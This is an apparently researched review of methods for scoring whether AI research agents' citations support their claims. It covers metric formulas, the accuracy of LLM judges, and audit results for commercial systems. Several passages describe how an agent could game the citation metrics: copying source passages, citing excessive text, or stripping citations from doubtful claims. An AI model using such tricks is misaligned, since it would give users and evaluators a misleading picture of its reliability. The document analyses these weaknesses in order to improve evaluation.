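ALCE treats each sentence as one claim, so a sentence with several facts passes or fails as a whole. Suppose a report states that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, and the source confirms only the launch. The sentence scores zero, but splitting it in two would give one supported claim out of two. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, includes this example in the instructions for its judge model (the language model that decides whether a text supports a claim). The judge must break each claim into its factual parts while preserving names, numbers, comparisons, causes and qualifiers. If the judge dropped the cause from "Sales fell because of the strike", the parts could become "sales fell" and "there was a strike", and a source might support both without connecting them.

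Not every sentence needs a citation. Gao and colleagues assume that all of them do, because nearly every sentence in their models' short answers carried information. This assumption lowers the scores of longer reports because they have introductions and conclusions. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a different rule in *WebCiteS*, a dataset of summaries of Chinese search results. A sentence needs a citation if it already has one, or if it doesn't follow from the other sentences that have one. A conclusion that only repeats cited findings is therefore exempt. Uncited sentences don't count as support under this rule, because otherwise a model could write the same uncited claim twice and each copy would support the other.

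Evaluators must also choose which sentences a citation covers. If a three-sentence paragraph has one citation at the end, ALCE gives the first two sentences zero, whatever the cited page contains. *Cited but Not Verified* applies the citation to all three. When the page supports all three sentences, applying the citation to all of them raises the paragraph's recall from 33% to 100%.

The evaluator then needs the source text. ALCE avoids most of the difficulty by having models cite 100-word passages from a fixed collection, so it is clear which text each citation refers to. Search agents usually cite whole web pages, which may be too long for the checking model. *L-CiteEval* (2024), a benchmark for models that read long documents, switched to a checker built for long texts. Shortening the source can also cause errors. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied citations to individual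 sentences in long documents and found that GPT-4o scored them lower than human annotators did. They explain that the cited extracts often contained phrases like "he" or "our method" without the context needed to tell what these referred to.

Human checking is expensive, so organizers sometimes check only some of the citations. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run with the US standards institute NIST, did this in its 2025 contest for systems that search and write cited answers. Assessors judged only the first document cited for each sentence (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). A sentence that needs two documents to support it can't get full marks under this rule.

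### Testing whether a source supports a claim

ALCE tests support with a classifier trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement (the hypothesis) follows from a text (the premise). If it does, the text *entails* the statement. Researchers have built large collections of correctly labeled text-statement pairs, and a model trained on them learns to label new pairs.

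Gao and colleagues use a classifier called TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on six of these collections, some from fact-checking research. It takes the cited passage P as the premise and the report's sentence s as the hypothesis, and outputs φ(P, s) = 1 if P entails s and 0 otherwise.

The classifier automates the "According to P" test but doesn't first rewrite the sentence to make sense by itself. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", which ALCE would check without working out what "it" refers to. Many newer evaluators instead use a general language model as the judge, which can read the whole answer for context and follow written instructions. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, which carry over into the scores.

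The instructions also determine how much inference the judge allows. *Dr.Credit* tells the judge to accept an equivalent paraphrase but reject a plausible inference. A judge that follows this instruction might reject the sentence about George Harrison's age, which Rashkin and colleagues accept.

### ALCE's formulas

Let a report contain sentences s₁ to sₙ, and let Cᵢ be the set of passages that sentence sᵢ cites. *Citation recall* for a sentence is

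R(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(all passages in Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1; otherwise R(sᵢ) = 0.

The report's recall is the average of R(sᵢ) over its n sentences, (1/n) × Σ R(sᵢ). Joining the passages allows a sentence to pass when it takes one fact from each of two sources.

*Citation precision* is meant to detect citations that add nothing. A citation c on sentence sᵢ is "irrelevant" if it meets both of these conditions:

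1. The passage doesn't support the sentence by itself: φ(c, sᵢ) = 0.
2. The other citations support the sentence without it: φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1.

A citation scores 1 if R(sᵢ) = 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The report's precision is the average score over all its citations.

Because R(sᵢ) must equal 1, every citation on a sentence without full support scores zero. Without this requirement, an unsupported sentence would have perfect precision. If all its citations together fail to support it, the citations left after removing one will also fail, so the second condition would never count any of them as irrelevant.

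Gao and colleagues do not penalize redundant citations. If each of two pages fully supports a sentence on its own, both citations count. They reason that people often cite more than they need to, and that readers may welcome the extra citations for something like medical advice.

The formulas go wrong when citations partly overlap. Suppose a sentence says the company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, passages 1 and 3 both report the launch, and passage 2 reports the funding. Passage 1 doesn't support the sentence alone, and passages 2 and 3 support it without passage 1, so passage 1 counts as irrelevant. Passage 3 does too, for the same reason. Precision is therefore one in three, even though the sentence would lose its support if passages 1 and 3 were both removed.

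Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly penalizes partial support. They knew that the human audit by Liu and colleagues had avoided this by counting a partly supporting citation when the citations together support the sentence and none does so alone. But the classifier couldn't recognize partial support, and ChatGPT did so poorly when they tested it in 2023.

### One report, three values of recall

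Suppose a report has ten sentences. Eight make claims that need a citation, and the other two are an introduction and a transition. Six of the eight carry citations, and the cited sources fully support five of those. Recall depends on which sentences the evaluator counts:

- 5 of all 10 sentences, or 50%
- 5 of the 8 that need a citation, or 62.5%
- 5 of the 6 that have one, or 83%

ALCE's definition gives 50%. The middle figure best shows how much of the report's substance a reader can check, but someone has to decide which sentences need a citation. The highest figure excludes the two claims that needed a citation but lacked one, so an agent could raise it by removing citations from its most doubtful claims.

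Xu and colleagues report two scores, one over every statement that needs a citation and one over only the statements that have one. They reason that someone using a commercial search product usually sees only the cited sources and may look only at the sentences that cite them. GPT-4o's two scores were similar, at 0.898 and 0.949. LongCite-8B, a small model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to cite, scored 0.559 over the statements that needed a citation and 0.846 over those that had one. On average, 45% of the statements in its answers had no citation.

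Suppose the six cited sentences have nine citations between them. Two are on the sentence that lacks full support, so they score zero. One of the other seven is irrelevant and also scores zero, so precision is 6/9, or 67%.

### Copying and over-citing

A text entails itself, so a system can get excellent citation scores by copying a source and citing it. Gao and colleagues tried this on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that each have several correct short answers. They measured correctness as the percentage of those short answers that appear in the response, and fluency through an automatic comparison with human writing.

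| Response | Citation recall | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, writing from five passages | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Copy of the top passage | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| Copy of that passage's first two sentences | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

Precision equaled recall for both copied responses. The two-sentence copy reads well but leaves out most of the answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that ALCE is robust to these shortcuts because it measures all three qualities.

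The evaluation is weaker against answers that copy the full passage. Their correctness was only about five points below ChatGPT's, so detecting the copying depends on the fluency score. Gao and colleagues warn that this score is sensitive to length and use it mainly as a sanity check. A citation score reported without any measure of answer quality does not protect against copying.

Another shortcut is to cite so much text for every sentence that some of it is likely to provide support. ALCE limits this by allowing at most three short passages per sentence. Zhang and colleagues let models choose how much to cite, so they also report the average length of a citation. GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens, or about six sentences, compared with 85 tokens for LongCite-8B. Zhang and colleagues think longer citations gave the commercial models an unfair advantage when summarizing government reports.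 The problem is worse when an agent cites a whole web page, because a reader may have to search thousands of words for the supporting sentence.

### Giving credit for partial support

Zhang and colleagues changed three of ALCE's rules and replaced the classifier with GPT-4o. A sentence gets a recall score of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A citation counts toward precision if it supports at least part of the sentence. An uncited sentence scores 1 if it is only an opening or a transition, or if it only summarizes or draws an inference from what the answer has already established.

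The same ten-sentence report gets a different score under these rules. Suppose its sixth cited sentence is half supported, both of that sentence's citations contribute something, and the irrelevant citation contributes nothing. Suppose also that the first source cited for each of the other five cited sentences is enough to support it.

| Rules | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 5/10 = 50% | 6/9 = 67% |
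| LongCite | 7.5/10 = 75% | 8/9 = 89% |
| TREC 2025 | 5.5/10 = 55% | 5.5/6 = 92% |

LongCite's recall gives a full point to each of the two sentences that needed no citation. If the agent added ten more transition sentences, LongCite's recall would rise to 17.5/20 (88%), while ALCE's would fall to 25%. Xu and colleagues criticize the LongCite rule for this reason and prefer to exclude such sentences.

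TREC also gives half marks for partial support, but an uncited sentence gets nothing, even if it is a transition. Assessors judge one citation per sentence, so TREC's precision can't show whether the second and third citations on a sentence are useful, which ALCE's precision was designed to detect. Precision and recall also have the same numerator, so recall equals precision multiplied by the share of sentences with a citation. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) points out that the two scores are identical when every sentence has one.

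Differences of this size also occur with real answers. Zhang and colleagues had people annotate 150 responses from three models, then scored the same responses with GPT-4o and with ALCE. GLM-4 got a citation precision of 67.5 from the annotators, 53.9 from GPT-4o following the same rules, and 29.1 from ALCE. Its recall was almost the same under the two automatic methods, at 47.6 and 46.1.

ALCE also ranked Zhang and colleagues' LongCite-9B above their LongCite-8B, while the annotators and GPT-4o ranked LongCite-8B higher. Because ALCE uses both a different judge and different rules, the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does show that "citation precision" figures from different papers shouldn't go in the same ranking.

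### Missing evidence and contradiction

A degree of support doesn't tell a developer what went wrong. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, introduced AttrScore, which sorts claims into three categories:

- *Attributable*: the source fully supports the claim.
- *Extrapolatory*: the source doesn't contain enough information to support it.
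- *Contradictory*: the claim conflicts with the source.

Their examples come from the search engine New Bing. When asked about German unemployment in 2020, it gave a rate of 4.31%, contradicting the 3.81% on the page it cited. When asked for the highest gas price in the United States in 2022, it answered $6.34 in California. The extract from the cited page included a national average of $4.865 and a list of ten states where gas cost more than $5, but no figure for California, so the answer is extrapolatory, though it may well be correct.

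ALCE gives both answers a score of zero, even though fixing the unemployment answer requires the system to read more carefully and fixing the gas price answer requires it to find a better source. The previous section's claim about a drug in people over 65 would also be extrapolatory.

Yue and colleagues judge one source at a time, which works for a short answer with one reference. But a sentence that combines facts from two pages looks extrapolatory when checked against either page alone. A long sentence can also contain one supported fact and one contradicted one, so no single label describes it. Yue and colleagues consider such mixtures very rare, but their real-world test set used only the first sentence that answered each question. Mixtures are probably more common in reports.

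Later evaluations use similar categories with plainer names. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how research agents revise their reports, a judge labels each claim "supported", "insufficient" or "contradictory". *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) adds a fourth label, "irrelevant". Turning these labels into a score requires choosing a value for "insufficient". Xu and colleagues tried both 0 and 0.5 when they compared AttrScore with their own method.

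### Judging a citation against everything retrieved

ALCE, LongCite and AttrScore compare a claim only with the sources cited for it. Xu and colleagues argue that the quality of a citation also depends on what else the system could have cited. In their example, an answer about inertia cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script supports the sentence, so it gets the top score for support, but a physics book would be a better source if the search had found one. They also criticize ALCE's precision score for giving no credit to a partly supporting citation, even when it's the best one available.

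CiteEval gives a judge model the question, the whole answer and all the retrieved passages. The judge first classifies the source of each statement as the retrieved text, the user's question, earlier parts of the answer, or the answering model's memory. For statements from the retrieved text, it then proposes edits to the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible one, and rates the citations from 1 to 5 in light of those edits.

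Across 1,000 test responses, CiteEval's scores for individual statements had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.61 for LongCite's recall metric, about 0.45 for versions of AttrScore, and about 0.41 for versions of ALCE. But the annotators rated the citations using CiteEval's guidelines, which also consider redundancy and credibility. The other metrics were at a disadvantage because they were designed to measure only support. The result shows that a model can apply these guidelines much as people do, but not whether CiteEval is better at detecting unsupported claims.

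CiteEval also excludes statements that come entirely from the model's memory, which is a drawback for measuring faithfulness. Xu and colleagues reason that no retrieved passage could support such a statement, so there is nothing correct to cite. In one of their examples, a sentence gives the molecular formula of phenol when the retrieved text mentions only its molar mass. The formula may be right, but it is a factual claim that the sources don't support. Annotators put only 3.1% of statements in this category, though the share could be higher for an agent that relies more on memory.

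Deng and colleagues keep these claims in the score by checking each sentence against its own citations and then against everything retrieved. A claim is attributed if its own citations support it, and grounded if the retrieved documents as a whole do. In the ten-sentence report, 5 of the 8 claims that need a citation are attributed. Suppose that two of the other three have support somewhere in the retrieved text. Then 7 of the 8 are grounded, so two claims have a citation problem and one has no basis in the sources. The two problems need different fixes, but ALCE's recall doesn't distinguish between them.

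Deng and colleagues define "citation recall" differently from ALCE, as the share of all supporting documents that the sentence cites. If five retrieved pages support a claim and the agent cites one of them, recall is 100% under ALCE's definition and 20% under theirs.

### Live pages or the text the agent saw

An evaluator can fetch the cited page again or use the text that the agent originally retrieved. *Cited but Not Verified* fetches live pages, so it tests what a reader would find by following the link. But websites move, delete and edit pages, put them behind paywalls and block automated visitors, so repeating the evaluation a month later could give a different score for the same report.

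A claim can also be judged unsupported because its source failed to download. The judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* labels a claim "insufficient" if the source text is only a "page not found" message. That's reasonable from the reader's point of view, but the agent may have read the page accurately before it disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) avoids this confusion by treating whether a page exists and whether it supports the claim as separate questions. *Cited but Not Verified* also separates them, by testing whether links work. At least 94% of links worked for every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model, so dead links explain little of those models' low support scores.

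The text an agent retrieved is the right evidence for deciding whether a claim is grounded, and a stored copy doesn't change. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, checks claims against a store of all the snippets the agent retrieved. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial products, which usually show only the cited sources. Stored snippets can also leave out a page's caveats.

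In systems with several agents, the one that writes the report may never see the retrieved pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* has annotators compare each sentence with the plan, one-page research notes and numbered list of web addresses that the writing agent received. This tests the writing agent fairly, but a sentence still counts as supported if it accurately repeats a note that misreports a page.

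Checking a claim against both the stored text and the live page gives more information than either check alone.

| Stored text supports the claim | Live page supports the claim | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent reported the page accurately |
| Yes | No | The page has changed, the download failed, or the snippet lacked a caveat |
| No | Yes | The agent wrote from memory, or the evidence is in a part of the page it didn't retrieve |
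| No | No | The claim is unsupported, or both checks missed the evidence |

Even a claim that passes both checks may come from an unreliable page. The August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found no benchmark that traces a claim from its citation to the source passage and then tests whether the source is reliable.

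## How reliable are the automated judges of support?

Nearly every published support rate comes from a judge model, so the judge's mistakes affect the result. The best judges of 2025 scored almost 90% on test sets with carefully checked labels. They agree with experts less often on real research reports, and they don't all err in the same direction. The human labels used to test them also contain more errors than one might expect.

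A judge can accept a citation that doesn't support the claim (a false positive) or reject one that does (a false negative). False positives raise the measured support rate and false negatives lower it, so an accuracy score alone doesn't show whether the rate is too high or too low. Even a perfect judge couldn't tell whether the agent used the cited page to write the claim, because it is given only the finished text of each.

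### AttributionBench and the judges of 2024

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines examples from seven datasets into one test. Each example pairs a claim with its evidence and a human label, and half are labeled "attributable" and half "not attributable". Four of the datasets supply both test examples and about 13,000 training examples. The other three supply only test examples, to show whether a trained judge can handle unfamiliar material. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages the two results. Random guessing would score about 50%.

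After training, GPT-3.5 scored 77.7% on the familiar datasets and 81.9% on the unfamiliar ones. GPT-4, without training but with instructions to reason step by step, scored 73.3% and 78.9%. No model scored above 62% on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists in many fields.

Li, Yue and colleagues then read 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In 66% of them, the model had missed or misread a detail. For example, it judged that a claim that a man had become a traitor to the Party was supported by evidence that he had fallen out of favor with the regime. In another 26.8%, the annotator and the model had different text, because annotators could read the whole web page and the model got only an extract.

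Stricter instructions barely helped. Telling the model to check every detail mostly replaced false positives with false negatives. Showing it the user's question could also make its judgments worse, because it sometimes rejected a supported claim for not answering the question.

### Faulty labels change the ranking

Some apparent errors by judges are errors in the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) pooled 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and used four language models to look for suspicious labels. Annotators inspected an example only if at least one model disagreed with its label and gave reasoning that passed three automated checks. Of the 344 examples they inspected, they found 117 mislabeled (6.7% of the full set) and 159 ambiguous (9.1%). The models were wrong about the other 68.

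Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases produced a test set called ClearFacts. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, ranked second on the original set but fifth on ClearFacts. On the original set it scored 73.4%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 72.7%. On ClearFacts it scored 81.2%, behind o1 at 85.4% and two open reasoning models it had previously beaten.

The cleaning method may favor large general models. People checked only the labels that differed from a language model's verdict, so a wrong label stayed in if it matched the verdicts of all four models. Every correction also moved a label toward some model's verdict. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but similar models may tend to give the same verdicts.

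The same selection probably explains why o1 scored 9.4% and a small Llama model scored 13.5% on the ambiguous examples, both far below chance. An example could enter this group only if a strong model had disagreed with its label, so other strong models would probably disagree with it too. Seo and colleagues instead suspect that the datasets follow different conventions for borderline cases.

The best result on ClearFacts was 88.7%, from o1 with nine worked examples in its instructions. *SEVA* (2026) uses ClearFacts to compare its own verifier with MiniCheck, which scores 81%, and a similar small model, which scores about 84%.

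### Judges disagree more on research reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments with those of experts on the same claims from research reports. The model and the experts agreed 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on citation precision, and the model was typically more lenient.

GPT-4o was also more lenient than the human assessors in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. They were choosing among three levels of support, and they agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. With partial support counted as half, the average support score was 53% using the assessors' labels and 64% using GPT-4o's. The two still ranked the competing systems similarly, so a judge can be useful for comparing systems even when its absolute scores are inaccurate.

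The assessors weren't always right, however. Another person reviewed 537 of the disagreements without relying on either label. On those from the main condition, this reviewer matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original assessor 31%. Agreement between assessors and GPT-4o rose to 72% when assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own.

Newer judges can be too strict. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a report about 25 topics. They had altered about 60% of its claims, for instance by calling the Taylor series a finite sum when the cited textbook says it is infinite. Six models proposed labels for 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a person reviewed them all. Only 18.4% of the pairs, or about 115, counted as supported.

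The judges' F1 scores on supported citations ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close together to rank on a sample of this size. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, though it was also one of the six models that had proposed the labels. Judges with similar scores made quite different errors, as two of them show. (The counts in the last column follow from the published F1 scores and false-negative rates.)

| Judge | F1 | Supported citations rejected | Unsupported citations accepted |
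|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 21 of 115 (18%) | about 71 of 509 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 54 of 115 (47%) | about 12 of 509 (2%) |

Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that judges reject good citations. That fits the results for GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted more citations than it wrongly rejected, partly because so many of the report's citations were bad.

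The choice of judge can change a published result severalfold. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five judges on the same answers. The most lenient marked about 3% of citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked 14% to 18%. Three of the judges also labeled the same 300 sentences. They mostly agreed on which citations were good, but when one judge flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

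Some studies report much better agreement. The judge in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, had a kappa of 0.82 with an expert's labels (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 on five classification tasks. These tasks have their own categories and instructions, so the same judges may not do as well on ordinary claim support.

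### DeepFact: specialists miss errors too

Human labels are a good test of a judge only if the labels are correct. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, checked this by hiding claims with known answers among those they gave to specialists. The specialists were PhD students with first-author publications in their fields, and they checked reports that research agents had written to answer the students' own questions. They judged whether the scientific literature supported each claim, which is a broader question than whether the cited page supports it and closer to whether the claim is true.

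Huang and colleagues created most of the hidden claims by taking real sentences from reports and planting an error of a kind that agents make, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The rest were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that a model and then a person had confirmed against the citation. The specialists knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

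That figure doesn't estimate their accuracy on an ordinary report, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors. A person who marked every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The specialists misjudged 56 claims, and since only 23 of the 143 were sound, they must have missed at least 33 planted errors.

Huang and colleagues propose to treat labels as provisional and revise them through a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

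1. A verifier, meaning an agent that checks claims, gives its own verdict on every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasoning already on file and changes the label if the new case is stronger.
4. The verifier receives its score only after these revisions.

The specialists served as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger verifier, and nobody told them how good the verifiers were. Their accuracy in labeling the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first round, they corrected their answers on 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a correct verdict, and wrong verdicts misled them on only 2.8%.

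On another 11.2%, the specialist and the verifier were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of these errors. Extra time with the claims therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The procedure reviews only disagreements, so errors the two share can go uncorrected.

The resulting benchmark contains 944 claims. The most accurate verifier on it is the team's own DeepFact-Eval, which searches for documents and then asks detailed follow-up questions about them. It judged 83.4% of test claims correctly with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The best rival system, also with GPT-4.1, judged 69.1% correctly.

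But DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three rounds that shaped those labels. Revising the benchmark this way could bias it toward DeepFact-Eval's reasoning and search habits, which may explain some of its lead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the risk and plan a new expert audit whenever revisions exceed 5% of the labels. The hidden claims are less vulnerable to this bias because their answers stay fixed whatever the verifiers argue, though planted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

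DeepFact-Eval also did well on outside datasets, which is some evidence against drift. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The team then examined the disagreements and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%, but they didn't examine the agreements, so this check could only raise the score.

### Recurring causes of error

Goo and colleagues warn that giving a judge only the beginning of each passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. They move a window through the full passage so that support anywhere in it counts. People also have trouble with long texts, and the TREC assessors sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of the sentence it was checking, and so accepted claims with only partial support.

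Checking numbers and dates can require arithmetic or a decision about precision. In an example from Li, Yue and colleagues, GPT-3.5 judged the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, by 2026 the team will not have played in the finals since a campaign 24 years earlier. GPT-3.5 calculated the date as 1994 and rejected the claim. Li, Yue and colleagues attribute the error to an inadequate extract, but 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the model seems to have failed at subtraction. Rounding is a matter of convention. If a source gives 1000.3 and the report gives 1000, Seo and colleagues count the case as ambiguous.

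Current judges seem better at noticing changed details. The judges Leung and colleagues tested rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest alterations and nearly all claims that reversed the source's meaning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that rejects almost everything will also reject most altered claims. GPT-OSS-120B also rejected nearly half of the good citations.

Small judges have more trouble with claims that combine facts from several passages. MiniCheck matched or beat some larger models on simpler examples in ClearFacts, but it scored 59.3% on a group that needs complex reasoning, where o1 scored 75.1%. Training on such claims can narrow the gap. Seo and colleagues generated claims that need several Wikipedia pages to verify and added them to another small judge's training data. That judge's score on the same group rose from 58.5% to 66.0%.

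Judges also fill gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge. One piece of evidence in AttributionBench says that "Pickler" and her partner won a season of "Dancing with the Stars". GPT-3.5 accepted it as support for a claim about Kellie Pickler, but the annotator did not, because the text gives only a surname. It's debatable whether that is a mistake, as with the surname cases in Rashkin and colleagues' study. Filling gaps becomes a serious problem when a judge accepts a claim because it is true, even though the source doesn't say so. The TREC study suggests that its human assessors may do this as well.

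A judge may also favor text from its own model family. Goo and colleagues list this among the known faults of model judges, citing earlier work on how models rate their own writing. None of the judge comparisons above isolates the effect of this bias on support scores. Using a judge from another company may not make the errors independent. In the TREC disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors.

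### Correcting a measured rate

The effect of a judge's errors on a support rate is simple to calculate if the error rates are known. Let θ be the true share of citations that support their claims, a the judge's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − b of the good citations and a share a of the bad ones, so the measured rate is

p = θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a.

Suppose a set of reports has 1,000 citations, of which 800 are good. A judge with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates (b = 18%, a = 14%) accepts 656 of the good citations and 28 of the 200 bad ones, so the measured rate is 68.4%. A judge with GPT-OSS-120B's rates (b = 47%, a = 2%) accepts 424 good citations and 4 bad ones, so the measured rate is 42.8%. The table also includes a lenient judge with b = 10% and a = 46%, the rates Goo and colleagues found for a small model, AttrScore-3B, on SciFact.

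| True support rate | Measured with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates | Measured with GPT-OSS-120B's error rates | Measured with AttrScore-3B's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 12% | 55% |
| 50% | 48% | 28% | 68% |
| 80% | 68% | 43% | 81% |
| 95% | 79% | 50% | 88% |

The lenient judge's estimate is almost exact when the true support rate is 80% but far off when it is 20%. All three judges also make systems look more alike than they are, because the measured difference between two systems is the real difference multiplied by 1 − a − b. A real 30-point gap, between 50% and 80%, becomes 20 points with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates and 13 with AttrScore-3B's.

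Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method for estimating prevalence from an imperfect test:

θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

For the first judge, (0.684 − 0.14) / 0.68 gives the true rate of 80%. Both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describe this correction for language models and estimate a and b from a human-labeled sample.

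The accuracy of the estimate depends on that sample. With 115 supported citations, a measured false-negative rate of 18% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 25%, so the corrected support rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 89%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − a − b is small, as it is for a weak judge. Correcting the total also doesn't identify which citations are bad. In the example, 144 of the 316 citations that the first judge rejects are good.

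Reusing error rates from another dataset is riskier still. On SciFact, the strictest judge in the study by Goo and colleagues accepted 25% of supported claims and 3% of unsupported ones. With those error rates, it could accept at most 25% of any set of citations, but it accepted at least 82% of those in the agents' answers. Putting 82% into the formula gives an impossible true support rate of 359%. The judge must reject far fewer good citations in agents' answers than it does on SciFact, perhaps because agents paraphrase their passages closely.

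A judge's error rate can also vary between the systems it evaluates. When Hwang and colleagues left out the reports from one product, Elicit, the judge's agreement with experts on citation recall rose from 69% to 75%. It is safer to have people label a random sample of citations from each system and estimate the judge's errors separately for each.

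## How often do current systems cite sources that do not support their claims?

In audits published in 2025 and 2026, the share of citations that did not support their claims was 6% for one Claude model with a search tool and 69% for GPT-5's web search. For the research agents that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell, it ranged from 10% to 50%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between products, but the auditors also asked different kinds of questions and counted different things.

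Four of the audits tested research agents from 2025. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used research tasks written by specialists. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) used questions about public controversies and technical subjects. *ResearcherBench* (2025) covers frontier AI research, and *ReportBench* covers academic survey topics. Among the other audits, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked the summaries that Google places above its search results, and *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Journalists assessed answers to questions about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC.

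| Audit | Systems and date | Sample | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 4 research agents and 12 models with search, April–May 2025 | 100 research tasks | Statement paired with a page it cites | 78–90% supported for agents, 39–94% for the other models |
| *ResearcherBench* | OpenAI, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok research agents, published July 2025 | Questions on AI research | Claim with a citation | 69–86% supported |
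| *ReportBench* | OpenAI and Gemini research agents, published August 2025 | Academic survey tasks | Statement with a citation | 79% and 73% supported |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 11 search and research products, August 27, 2025 | 303 questions | Citation | 31–79% supported |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Google AI Overviews, March 13–April 21, 2026 | 98,020 claims in 7,491 overviews | Claim, checked against every page the overview cites | 89% supported |
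| *OpenBioRQ* | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, published June 2026 | 4,649 citations with real identifiers | Citation | 37% fully supported, 47% partly |
| EBU | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, published October 2025 | News questions in 14 languages | Whole answer | 31% had serious sourcing problems |

None of these rates comes from a model released in autumn 2026. The newest models in the table are the three in OpenBioRQ. Onweller and colleagues' May 2026 evaluation included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found support rates of 39% to 77% for the commercial models. Later models may not do better. In DeepTRACE, GPT-5's web search had a lower support rate than GPT-4.5's (31% against 40%), but GPT-5's research mode reached 79%, so how a product uses a model can evidently matter more than which model it uses.

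OpenBioRQ's 37% makes the citations look worse than they are because it excludes partial support, which its judge labeled separately. Giving half credit for partial support would raise the rate to 61%. The share of citations pointing to the wrong paper was 16% according to one judge model and 11% according to another. Only 4% of GLM-5.1's citations fully supported their claims, a far lower share than for the other two models, but it produced just 97 citations with real identifiers.

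### DeepTRACE's two matrices

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues checked each statement against every source the product listed, much as Deng and colleagues checked sentences against everything retrieved.

They used browser scripts to submit their questions on the products' public websites. A language model split each answer into statements, and the team built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the *citation matrix* C, an entry is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the *factual support matrix* F, an entry is 1 if a judge model classifies the source as supporting the statement. The example below overlays the two grids for an invented answer with four statements and three sources.

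| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | Cited, supports | | Supports |
| Statement 2 | Cited | Supports | Supports |
| Statement 3 | | Cited | |
| Statement 4 | | | Cited, supports |

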